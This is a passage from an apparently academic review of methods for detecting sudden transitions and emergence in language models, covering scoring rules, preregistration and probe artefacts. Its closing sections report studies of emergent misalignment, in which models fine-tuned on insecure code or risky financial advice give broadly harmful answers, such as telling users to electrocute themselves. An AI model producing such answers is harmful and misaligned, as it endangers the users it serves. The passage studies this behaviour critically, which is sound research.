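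They make a similar objection to an earlier study, which found that models improved smoothly at predicting the correct options. The models also got better at predicting the incorrect options, and the two trends separated only near the end of training. So although a continuous measure can show that an apparent jump is false, it can also hide a threshold.

These results are good evidence of a threshold but not of a jump. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve changes slope but might well fail a minimum-jump rule. Du and colleagues used continuous measures only for the exam questions, so the thresholds for the word problems still depend on all-or-nothing scoring. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokenizer, and they warn against comparing losses between models trained on different text.

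### Thousands of models on one curve

Sun and Wang (2025) argued in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis* that most claims of sharp jumps rest on a few well-known models. They analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores varied continuously with the number of parameters, sometimes in waves, until they levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

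Averaging results across different models can hide jumps. GPT-3 and LaMDA made their jumps in arithmetic at different sizes, so the average of the two families would rise in two half-sized steps. With dozens of families, each jumping at its own size, the average could look like a gentle slope. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to a model's progress. Du and colleagues point out that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark because it was trained on more and better-filtered text.

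The make-up of the sample adds to the problem. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) describes a leaderboard sample of the same size, 1,186 models. Of these, 63 per cent were fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further, and 54 per cent used the Llama architecture. Many of the models are therefore closely related and don't provide independent evidence. Only 2 per cent had between 35 and 80 billion parameters, so evidence of an ability that first appears at 50 billion would have to come from about two dozen models.

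The statistical method fits a smooth curve to the scores, so continuity is partly an assumption, and a real step would appear as a steep slope. Sun and colleagues also allowed for differences between architectures. The simplest such adjustment moves each architecture's curve up or down, which does not line up jumps that occur at different model sizes.

The relationship between size and score also changed over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) divides the older version of the leaderboard into periods. In a later period, extra training compute brought little or no improvement on any of six benchmarks except MMLU. The paper attributes this to outdated benchmarks or to test questions leaking into the training data. Either could let newer small models catch up with older large ones, which would flatten a curve that combines the two groups.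 Sun and Wang's result is good evidence that parameter count alone doesn't determine when abilities appear across public models, but it can't show whether jumps occur within a single model family.

Pooling different questions can have the opposite effect and make steady changes look sudden. In the invented example below, the scores on easy and hard questions each change by 10 points at every step.

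| Accuracy (%) | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Hard questions | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| All questions | 35 | 35 | 35 | 45 | 55 |

The overall score stays flat for three model sizes and then rises sharply. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in real models. As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again, so the two trends cancelled out at first. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking performance at each difficulty level separately before claiming that an ability has emerged.

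### A transition in the probe

In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes spending four months mistaking a phase transition caused by the probe for a property of the model. Probes of this kind feed a model its own output, for example by repeatedly asking it to revise an answer. Vera Zúñiga arranged tokens in a ring and visited each position in random order. At each position, the model sampled a new token at a fixed temperature, based only on the nearest few tokens on either side.

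To test whether small differences spread, Vera Zúñiga ran two rings that were identical except for one token. Both used the same random numbers and the same order of visits, so any later difference between them must have come from that token.

At low temperatures the ring froze and the differences died out, while at higher temperatures they could persist. The critical temperature separating these regimes was between 0.4343 and 0.4391. At that one temperature, the exponents for the survival and density of the differences both matched the values for directed percolation, a standard physical model of activity that either spreads or dies out.

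However, the frozen ring consisted mostly of line breaks. At a temperature of 0.02, they filled 81 of its 96 positions, and the supposed critical temperature was where they filled about half. The model, Pythia-410m, is normally given much longer passages. When Vera Zúñiga had it always choose the likeliest token from this very short context, it reached a line break from 18 of 24 random starting points and produced only line breaks from then on.

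Several controls support this explanation:

- Adding a single token that marks the beginning of a text reduced the frozen share of the ring from 74.4 to 24.1 per cent, with no change to the model's parameters.
- The collapse occurred only when the model saw one or two tokens on each side. With wider windows, Pythia behaved much like the other models.
- Masked language models, which learn to fill in a missing token from the text on both sides, showed no transition. Vera Zúñiga had predicted this in a pre-registration. Even at a temperature of 0.02, the surviving differences never fell below 0.547 on the normalised scale.
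- In ordinary text generation, an altered token never healed in any of 96 trials, because the model does not go back and replace earlier tokens.

The first two controls are the most convincing because they changed the probe but kept the same model. The third changed both the models and the construction. Vera Zúñiga's conclusion that the transition comes from the probe is slightly too strong. GPT-2 medium did not collapse in the same construction, so the transition also requires a model that falls back on one token when it has little context. Still, the transition does not describe how Pythia behaves in normal use.

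### Changing the model and the probe separately

Vera Zúñiga proposes a general test for such measurements. The researcher first changes the model while keeping the construction fixed, then changes the construction while keeping the model fixed. A reading that responds only to changes in the construction is a property of the probe. For example, the growth rate of differences varied with the width of the window in the same way across 19 models, so this pattern could not provide information about any particular model.

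The growth rate itself did change during training. Vera Zúñiga kept the construction fixed and applied the probe to successive checkpoints of Pythia-410m. Differences shrink when the rate is negative and spread when it is positive. The rate was −0.02 at step 256, 0.07 at step 512 and 0.19 at step 1,000, then stayed between about 0.16 and 0.18 up to step 143,000. Its sign varied between seeds before the crossing, but it was positive in all 48 runs afterwards. The rate did not simply track the model's loss, because it barely changed later in training while prediction error fell by more than half.

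This is good evidence that the probe detected a change in the model, but a rate can pass smoothly through zero, so the crossing is not evidence of a phase transition. Vera Zúñiga saw the crossing only in Pythia and found no other public model family with checkpoints at the right stage of training. The growth rate was also useless for comparing finished models, because their ranking changed from one seed to another. The share of the ring occupied by the most common token ranked ten models much more consistently, even when the construction changed. The same probe can produce one reading that tracks training and another that distinguishes models, so researchers have to test each reading separately.

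### Checks to include in a criterion

Researchers whose criterion relies on an all-or-nothing score should choose a second, continuous measure in advance and state what a model with no ability would score on it, as Du and colleagues did with the Brier score of 0.75. If the main score jumps while the second measure improves steadily from that baseline, the researchers can claim a sudden change in completed tasks, but not in the underlying skill. If both change sharply, the scoring rule is a less likely explanation for the jump.

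The method also needs calibration on a system with a known answer. Vera Zúñiga used the Domany–Kinzel automaton, a simple grid of cells that switch on or off by chance. In one special case, mathematicians can predict exactly how a difference will spread. The probe matched the prediction in every cell at six settings. At a setting where the prediction should not hold, the probe produced 16 mismatches, which showed that the check could fail.

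Calibration has to use the same amount of data as the real experiment. Vera Zúñiga had to retract one result because the calibration used 512 positions and 200 passes round the ring, while the experiment used 96 positions and 40 passes. For a scoring rule, a researcher could simulate a step and a gradual improvement with the planned number of models and test questions, then check whether the criterion distinguishes them.

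Finally, the criterion should include a control in which no transition should appear, such as Vera Zúñiga's masked language models. In a training experiment, this could be a network that cannot learn the real task because its training answers were randomly shuffled. If the method still finds a sudden improvement on that task, the result is a false alarm. The researcher should score and analyse the control in the same way as the main experiment, because an error in either the scoring or the analysis can create the jump.

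In a later analysis, Vera Zúñiga used the wrong formula for the uncertainty in a difference between four measurements. The formula gave about half the correct uncertainty, which produced a false positive. The study had a pre-registration, a power calculation and a fixed rule for when to stop collecting data, but none of these exposed the mistake. Zúñiga found it the same day, while designing a follow-up experiment and working out the correct uncertainty from first principles.

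## Fixing criteria before the data or searching the data first

Vera Zúñiga's false positive came from a registered study, so fixing a plan in advance doesn't guarantee a correct result. Some researchers would rather start by searching the data with as few assumptions as possible, because they can't write a criterion for a transition they haven't imagined.

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, by Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, argues for searching the data first. Physicists need intuition and prior knowledge to find a good order parameter, and researchers who choose one by hand for a language model can miss a transition or create a false one. A score can also stay flat while the model switches to a different way of reaching the same answers. If a researcher had registered a test of arithmetic accuracy, neither that switch nor a sudden change in tone would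 count as a result.

The opposing argument is that adjusting thresholds after seeing the data can make noise look like emergence, as Xun (2026) warns in *Lagged Coupling*. If a researcher tries five measures with four thresholds each, and each of the 20 combinations independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

### Searching without a chosen measure

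The method that Arnold and colleagues use compares everything the model writes on either side of a candidate point:

1. Choose a setting, such as a number in the prompt, and a row of evenly spaced values for it.
2. At each value, generate thousands of short texts. The model's token probabilities also give the probability of each text at every other value.
3. For each midpoint between neighbouring values, pool the L values to its left and the L values to its right.
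4. For each text, compute r, the probability that it came from the side it really came from, given how likely each side was to produce it. Average 2r − 1 over all the texts.
5. Plot this average against the midpoint. Peaks mark candidate transitions.

The average is 0 if the two sides produce the same texts equally often and 1 if no text could come from both sides. Suppose a model answers "True" 10 per cent of the time on the left and 90 per cent on the right. The answer more common on its side has r = 0.9 and contributes 0.8, while the less common one has r = 0.1 and contributes −0.8. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64.

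Arnold and colleagues first tried a case with a known answer, asking models whether a number was larger than 42 and varying the number. The distance peaked at 42 for two models trained to follow instructions and stayed flat for models without that training. They then used a bare number as the whole prompt, and every Pythia model showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because it encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 up as two. Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenizers don't treat common numbers differently, had no peak there. The search thus found a transition that few people would have thought to register a test for.

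The search also produced candidates that were not transitions. Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using seven very short prompts. With one checkpoint on each side (L = 1), the distance peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed sharply at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been. A larger L suppresses such outliers. A complete change at one checkpoint, followed by a complete reversal, would give a distance of 1 with L = 1 but only about 0.09 with L = 6. With L = 6, a peak remained near step 80,000. The parameters of one layer were changing quickly at about that time, but whether the two are connected is an open question.

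### Word statistics in a small transformer

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for changes that might not show up in the training loss. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text, divided it into windows of 21 words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

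Several measures changed around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one unit of training time). The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. For their main order parameter, Hong and Hong divided the variance of the word count per window by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. For correct words, the ratio started near 1 and ended well below it, while for incorrect words it did the opposite. They interpret this flip as a reorganisation of the model's language.

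There is a simpler explanation for the flip. A window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones, so the natural baseline is a binomial distribution rather than a Poisson. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 5 to 90 per cent, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The flip would therefore occur even if the model learned to spell gradually. The two ratios are also not independent evidence, because each word is counted as either correct or incorrect.

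The rise in word length is better evidence, because spelling more words correctly doesn't automatically make the correct ones longer. But its timing is uncertain, because Hong and Hong place the transition at epochs 230 to 250 in their statistics, yet describe the model as still approaching it at step 300 and going through it at step 350. A rule written beforehand for locating the change would have given a single time for it.

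### What a search can establish

Testing a claim about training in general requires new training runs, but some conclusions from a search can be tested without them. The Pythia models are already trained, for example, so anyone can generate more text on either side of 2021 and measure the difference as precisely as they like.

A peak also needs a minimum height. In a series of independent random numbers, a third of the interior points are higher than both their neighbours, so a search will always return candidates. The largest candidate will tend to look bigger than it is. If 20 changes are all the same size and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the largest measured change will exceed the true size by about 9 points on average, and a second measurement of the same change would usually be smaller.

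A search also depends on assumptions. Arnold and colleagues had to choose the prompts, the length of the texts, the spacing of the grid and the value of L. A large distance shows only that the texts differ, which could reflect a new ability or just a change in punctuation. Without fresh data, a search can therefore justify a precise description of the models it covered and a hypothesis about others.

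### What a registration contains

A registration states the hypothesis, the measure, the settings, the number of runs, the exclusions and the statistical test. It should also say which conclusion follows from each possible result.

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, fixed even the wording of the conclusions in advance. The experiment used a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that had learned about cause and effect but, on some problems, answered from misleading correlations instead. Xun tried to correct this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The registered measure was a constant error in the model's answers, which had to fall to 0.08 or below. It was 0.382 without steering, 0.311 at half dose and 0.264 at full dose. Under the registered plan, this result meant that steering had failed and ruled out a follow-up experiment. The plan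 also included verdicts for intermediate results, too little statistical power and patterns that fitted no category.

The steering test was itself an amendment to the original design, in which a detector decided when to steer. The detector did not trigger on any of the 2,400 outputs that needed steering, so Xun wrote a new plan without it and archived the plan before collecting the new data. Such an amendment is legitimate because it is made before the results it governs exist. Xun's log still contains the mistaken first entry on the failed test, which said that steering had changed the model's behaviour without benefit. Xun corrected this in a later entry after finding that no steering had taken place.

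Fixing a conclusion in advance doesn't make it true, however. Xun's registered conclusion was that the whole family of linear steering directions at that site is bounded, but the experiment tested only two ways of constructing a direction, at no more than two doses.

A verdict table can also have gaps. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) registers a criterion for a 2.8-billion-parameter model before any measurements on it. The model counts as crossing a threshold if its loss falls steadily by more than 10 per cent, a deviation score stays high for at least five steps, and the deviation starts after the learning. The plan names outcomes for learning alone, deviation alone, neither, and all three conditions, but not for a run in which both occur and the deviation comes first.

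In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun allowed for an "indeterminate" verdict, and one registered test produced it. The test classified the trend at each of six model sizes as falling, rising or neither. Three were falling and three were neither, so there was no majority. One of the falling results depended on a confidence interval that excluded zero by about six trillionths. Fixing the rule in advance prevented any argument over how to count that result, but did not make it good evidence. Xun then proposed, as an explanation for the verdict, that three aspects of the model develop at different speeds. This explanation came after the verdict, so it needs its own test.

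### Showing when the plan was written

Readers need some assurance that the plan came before the results. Xun recorded a hash of each plan, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The code changes if anyone edits the file. But a hash in the author's own log shows only that the file matches the log, and an author could write both after seeing the results. Xun also used MD5, an old hash function for which people can deliberately make two different files with the same hash. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

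Many researchers instead save their plan as a commit in Git, a system that records successive versions of a project. The dates come from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the history. None of this suggests that Xun did anything improper, and a self-kept record is easier to believe when the result is not what the author hoped for. Still, readers have to trust the author in a way that an outside registry would make unnecessary.

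A registry such as AsPredicted or OSF puts its own date on a plan, but that date doesn't show whether the data already existed. A researcher could also privately register several plans and mention only the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes every registration public after a set period.

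### A registered test of grokking

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, registered a test of whether the similarities between independently trained networks change when the networks grok, much as the physics of disordered magnets describes for copies of a magnet. Separate copies of such a magnet all resemble one another to the same degree in some conditions, but in others they settle into many different states, and the similarities between pairs spread out or cluster.

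The experiment used 64 networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, in four groups of 16. Three groups trained on 25, 30 and 40 per cent of the possible sums, and a control group trained on random answers. The plan was to compare every pair of networks within a group before and after grokking, then use the dip test to see whether the distribution of similarities had gained or lost peaks.

A group qualified only if at least 12 of its 16 networks had saved checkpoints from both stages. All 16 did in the 40 per cent group, 11 did in the 30 per cent group and none did in the 25 per cent group. One more network would have qualified the 30 per cent group, but Opus and Lu declined to extend its five unfinished runs because they had already seen the results.

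The analysis of the remaining group had a serious fault in how it aligned the networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so the units have to be aligned before their parameters are compared. Opus and Lu's program reordered the weights but not the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. It also did not account for the order of components inside the attention heads. The reordered network therefore no longer computed the same function as the original, and the similarities were not valid for the registered question.

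An earlier check had missed this error because it used the same faulty program to scramble a network and then restore it. The perfect match it found showed only that the program could undo its own work. Comparing the network's answers before and after the reordering would have revealed the error.

The registration also contained a validity gate for numerical precision. The 32-bit and 64-bit calculations of each similarity had to agree to within one part in a million. All 120 pairs failed, both before and after grokking, so the registered verdict was "undetermined". But Opus and Lu later estimated that normal rounding error in a sum over 227,313 parameters is about 57 times the permitted difference, so a correct program would probably have failed too. The gate blocked an invalid analysis, but for a reason unrelated to the alignment error. With a realistic tolerance, the invalid similarities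 would have gone through to the registered test.

About four hours after producing the results, Opus and Lu added a more lenient gate, which the same data passed. The measured change in the dip was 0.012, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.017 to 0.034. This looks like modest evidence that nothing happened, but the dip test had zero power. It detected none of the simulated changes in a power simulation that Opus and Lu ran ten days later, although the registration had required the simulation before the analysis. The standard deviation of the similarities had also grown 5.6-fold, which the dip test does not pick up because it responds to separate peaks, not width. That growth is itself hard to interpret because it comes from the faulty alignment.

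Opus and Lu also did not compare similarities in the control group at matching epochs, so they can't rule out that continued training alone changes these similarities. They saved the checkpoints 499 and 999 epochs later than planned. They improved on the registered control, which would have swapped the 113 possible answers in a consistent way that a network could still learn, by giving each sum its own random answer instead.

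Registration did achieve something here. It kept the dip result from becoming a confirmed finding of no change, and it lets readers separate good amendments from doubtful ones. For example, Opus and Lu replaced their original similarity measure before any network had finished training. That measure was the share of test questions on which two networks agree, and two networks that are each 99 per cent accurate must agree at least 98 per cent of the time. The replacement followed from arithmetic, whereas the lenient gate followed from seeing the results. (The dates come from their own Git history.)

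Registration could not ensure that the code matched the plan or that anyone ran the controls. Tests with known answers would help check the code, and the analysis script could be set to stop if the control or power results are missing. All 64 networks took about 3.4 hours to train on one local computer, so generating fresh data for a corrected study would take little time.

### Registering against the next model

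Registering a plan "before the data" proves little when the language model already exists, because a researcher can question the model privately and register the plan afterwards. This makes p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result) easy. Thomas and colleagues propose developing a procedure on current models, registering it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The developer's public release date then shows that the plan came first.

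Thomas and colleagues tested this by applying 11 configurations of prompts and sampling settings to 20 models from four companies, on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and a configuration counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of them as AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, and a configuration counted as a hack if the model chose the second day as lower in calories at least 53 per cent of the time. A configuration that had hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9 per cent) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7 per cent). In their registered test on the first new model, six of seven hacks failed.

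For comparison, about 24 per cent of all the valid diary results listed crossed the threshold. After a successful hack, the next model crossed it 27 per cent of the time, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. Most of these hacks were probably luck, since even random guessing would reach 53 out of 100 about 31 per cent of the time. For the reviews, the figures are 12 and 26 per cent, which suggests that some of the bias carried over to the next model. The protocol still helps guard against lucky results, because a new model provides a fresh test, whereas an old model with its temperature at zero would give nearly the same answers to the same 100 questions.

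Thomas and colleagues also planted real effects in the diary data. The next model detected them again about as often as the original model did on resampled data, so the protection did not noticeably reduce statistical power. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The same approach could work for sudden changes that appear as a user varies a setting, such as the difficulty of a task. Song and Cai's agents collapsed at a state size that differed between models, so a registration for the next model should specify the size and width of the drop but allow its location to vary. The approach is less useful for changes during training, because developers rarely release the checkpoints of commercial models.

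### A forecast of gradual change

Registered forecasts can also be informative when they fail. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 language models on emotional-support conversations. Six of their ten registered predictions failed. One of the six was that emotional calibration (how well a reply matches the intensity of the user's feelings) would improve gradually from smaller to larger models in a family. A break in the curve would count against it.

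Huang and colleagues report jumps in all four model families they examined. They compared models using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that the larger model scores higher minus the chance that the smaller one does. The largest delta between neighbouring models was 0.53 for GPT-5.4, 0.61 for Claude 4.5 and 0.91 for both Gemini 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, all above their threshold for a jump. They had predicted the opposite, so they probably did not choose the analysis in order to find jumps.

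Delta measures how little two sets of scores overlap, so it is a poor test of whether a rise is gradual. If three models always scored 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0, delta would be 1 at both steps even though the improvement was perfectly steady. A better registration would have specified a test that a steady rise could pass. The Qwen series also had only three sizes, too few to fit the curve with a break that Huang and colleagues wanted. They did not apply their general standard for strong emergence here, which required three detection methods to agree. The forecast failed by the threshold they used, but gradual improvement remains possible.

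### A registration for a steering experiment

The invented example below asks whether a model begins to agree with false statements suddenly as the steering dose increases.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where 1 adds the full steering vector |
| Behaviour measure | Share of 200 listed false statements for which "agree" is more probable than "disagree" |
| Continuous companion | Average log-odds of "agree" against "disagree" for the same statements |
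| Minimum jump | A rise of at least 40 points between neighbouring doses within one run |
| Seeds | 12 fine-tuning runs with seeds 101 to 112; seeds 113 to 115 replace crashed runs, in that order |
| Control | A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer in every run |
| Gate 1 | At dose 0 the answers match the unsteered model; at dose 1 a separate script confirms that the activations moved by the intended vector |
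| Gate 2 | Every run agrees with at most 20 per cent of the statements at dose 0 |
| Gate 3 | "Agree" and "disagree" together receive at least 90 per cent of the probability at every dose |
| Gate 4 | The random vector causes a qualifying jump in at most one run |
| Power | Before the first run, simulated steps of 50 points must pass in at least 95 per cent of experiments, and simulated straight lines in at most 1 per cent |
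| Amendments | Valid only if dated before the data they govern; later changes appear as exploratory, beside the original verdict |
| Record | The full plan and analysis code go to a public registry before the first run |

The verdict depends on how many of the 12 runs contain a qualifying jump.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 9 to 12 runs jump, and in at least 9 of them half or more of the total rise in log-odds occurs between the same two doses | Sudden change in both the answers and the underlying preference |
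| 9 to 12 runs jump, but fewer than 9 meet the log-odds condition | Sudden change in the answers only |
| 4 to 8 runs jump | Mixed result; report each run |
| 0 to 3 runs jump | No sudden change of the registered size |
| Any gate fails, or fewer than 12 runs finish | No verdict |

Each answer flips when its log-odds pass zero, so if all 200 statements start with similar log-odds, a steady increase will flip most of them at nearly the same dose. The plan counts jumps within each run because they may occur at different doses in different runs.

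A rough calculation suggests that, with 200 independent statements, the simulation should show a true step of 50 points as at least 40 points in about 99 per cent of runs, so nine successes out of 12 are almost certain. A straight climb from 10 to 90 per cent rises by 8 points per dose and will almost never qualify. A true step of exactly 40 points would qualify in about half of the runs, and the verdict would then be "mixed" about 85 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore suitable for steps of 50 points or more, and the registration should include this limit. The simulation must also allow for similar statements flipping together.

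A pilot on three other runs should check that the gates can be passed. Such a pilot would have revealed the problem with Opus and Lu's precision gate. It can also help choose the dose range, as long as its runs don't count towards the verdict.

### Exploring on some runs and confirming on others

Researchers can combine the two approaches by searching one set of runs freely, writing down what they find as a precise criterion, and testing it on runs they have not examined. Hong and Hong could train five more small models and, before examining them, register the prediction that the average length of correct words will rise by at least half a character between epochs 200 and 300 in each one. New seeds would test whether the change recurs with the same text and architecture. A claim about language models in general would also require tests with other texts and architectures.

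The data searched and the data used for confirmation have to come from different runs, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are too alike to serve as fresh data. With the PolyPythias models, a researcher could search five of the ten seeds at each size and confirm the findings on the other five. Those runs are already public, so readers would have to trust that the researcher had not looked at the second five during the search.

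Splitting the runs leaves fewer for each stage, which lowers the chance of detecting a modest change. If researchers can list all their candidate measures and locations beforehand, they may do better testing every candidate on all the runs and correcting for the number of tests. Splitting is most useful for changes that nobody thought to list, like the one at 2021. A developer with a single large training run can't split it, but could search earlier models and register the resulting criterion before training the next model.

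## What happens to transitions named after the data are seen

To find a transition in a finished experiment, a researcher has to choose a behaviour measure, an amount of smoothing, a window of training steps, an axis scale, a cut-off and a run to plot. Each choice can be reasonable and still change whether the researcher finds a transition. For example, a five-checkpoint moving average turns a jump of 40 points between neighbouring checkpoints into five rises of 8 points. A rule that requires a rise of at least 30 points between neighbouring checkpoints would then count the jump as a transition in the raw curve but not in the smoothed one.

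Trying many such choices raises the risk of a false finding, but the figure of 64 per cent for 20 tests at the 5 per cent level applies to independent tests. Repeated tests on one experiment are rarely independent, because they use the same data. Moving a cut-off from 30 to 35, for example, reclassifies only some of the answers, so the two results will usually agree. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false finding in 20 one-sided tests falls to about 34 per cent. It is about 14 per cent if the correlation is 0.9, and 5 per cent, the same as for a single test, if the tests are perfectly correlated.

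Readers can't easily correct for this afterwards, because they don't know how many times the researcher looked at the data, and the researcher may not know either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the argument, known as the garden of forking paths, that a p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran only one test, because different data would have led to a different test. Someone who sees a curve rise fastest around step 200 and tests only that step has in effect searched the whole curve, so the test needs the higher cut-offs used for an unknown change point.

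*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) measured how much such choices mattered in one published study, which had tested for a break in a time series. It repeated the analysis in 3,072 reasonable ways. Only six matched the original on all four outcomes, and about a third contradicted the direction of at least one of its claims. Agreement on all four is a demanding standard, and in another third at least one statistical model could not be fitted. Even so, the published result was among the rarer ones the data could have produced.

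### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful answers, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

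The original study shows how much selection after the fact can change a result. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team chose their eight main questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On those questions, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The effect still appeared on the registered questions, but it was less than a third as large. Most later studies have nevertheless used the eight selected questions.

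### A transition in a minimal adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a transition during the fine-tuning itself. They made the trainable part of the model very small by using a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns only two vectors, a and b. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W + s·b·aᵀ,

where s is a fixed scale. For an input x, the adapter adds s(a·x)b to the output. The addition always lies along b, and its size depends on how well x matches a. Researchers can therefore follow much of what the model learns by tracking one vector.

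According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner's team found that the adapter learned its direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, with a matching change in misaligned behaviour. They also used two internal markers. One was a peak in the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that the training examples call for at each step. The other was a turn in the direction of the learned vector, measured by comparing its position at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

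c(t) = cosine of the angle between b(t − 5) − b(t) and b(t + 5) − b(t).

A vector moving in a straight line gives −1, a right-angle turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. A vector that wanders at random also gives a value near 0, because random movements in many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The measure can therefore rise just because learning has slowed and noise makes up more of the movement.

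Several signs at the same step are more persuasive than one, but these signs are not independent. A large gradient moves the vector further, so a gradient peak and a turn in the vector can easily occur together.

### Cycles of bad and good data

Anyone repeating the experiment can treat these markers as predictions, however Turner's team arrived at them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, did so with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Their data consisted of 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also ran the reverse order to look for hysteresis (a dependence on the path taken). They used both a single rank-1 adapter and a larger rank-32 adapter that covered more of the model.

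To measure behaviour, they asked the usual eight questions 50 times each and had another model, GPT-4o mini, score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With 400 answers and a misalignment rate of 20 per cent, the standard error is at most about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a large change on these eight questions. But eight questions are a small sample of what users might ask. One of them, "How do I make a quick buck?", is also on the same subject as the training data, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes. If a model trained on risky financial advice always gave misaligned answers to that question and never to the other seven, its misalignment rate would be 12.5 per cent without any broad misalignment.

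Rao and colleagues reproduced the basic effect, a sharp rise in misalignment soon after training on risky answers began. The internal markers did not consistently follow this rise. The gradient norm had no clear peak except one near step 200, which the researchers call spurious. The learned vector turned sharply near step 200 in the first phase, but not in the later phases. Over the whole cycle, its direction oscillated whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

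This is decent evidence against a marker that works every time, but weaker evidence against the original transition. The peak and the turn both came near step 200 of the first phase, the phase that resembles Turner's experiment, so a supporter could count this as a partial replication. Rao and colleagues had no rule for how high a peak must be, or how close to the change in behaviour, so their plan doesn't settle which reading is right. Their comparison also mixes two experiments, because the
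turn comes from the single adapter while the gradient plot and misalignment rates come from the larger one.

Timing is another difficulty. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites work by Arnold and Lörch (2025) in which behaviour changed well after the gradient peak. On that account, one should expect a gap between the two. But a prediction that allows a gap of any length could not be refuted, so it needs a maximum length.

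### The answer-length confound

When Rao and colleagues switched to safe answers, misalignment dropped within five training steps (40 examples) and stayed low even after they went back to risky answers. At first, this recovery was the most striking result, and a brief correction seemed to have made the model immune.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, renewed training on risky answers made the model misaligned again. They conclude that answer length largely explained the apparently instant recovery. Their evidence is clearest for the loss of the model's immunity to renewed risky training. They say less about how many more examples the model needed to recover once the lengths matched.

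Length could matter in at least two ways. If the safe answers were three times as long as the risky ones, 40 of them would contain as much text as 120 risky ones, so counting examples would understate the amount of corrective training. The model might also learn to write longer answers with more caveats, which the judge may score as better aligned. Rao and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately. Their control, which shortens the answers, also removes content, perhaps including the warnings that made them safe.

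Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity to the form of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content as close as they could. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 per cent. In one model, the internal direction associated with misalignment after medical training was similar to the one after financial training (cosine 0.77) but almost unrelated to the one after training on insecure code (−0.04). A marker found with one dataset may therefore fail with another, even if both make the model misbehave.

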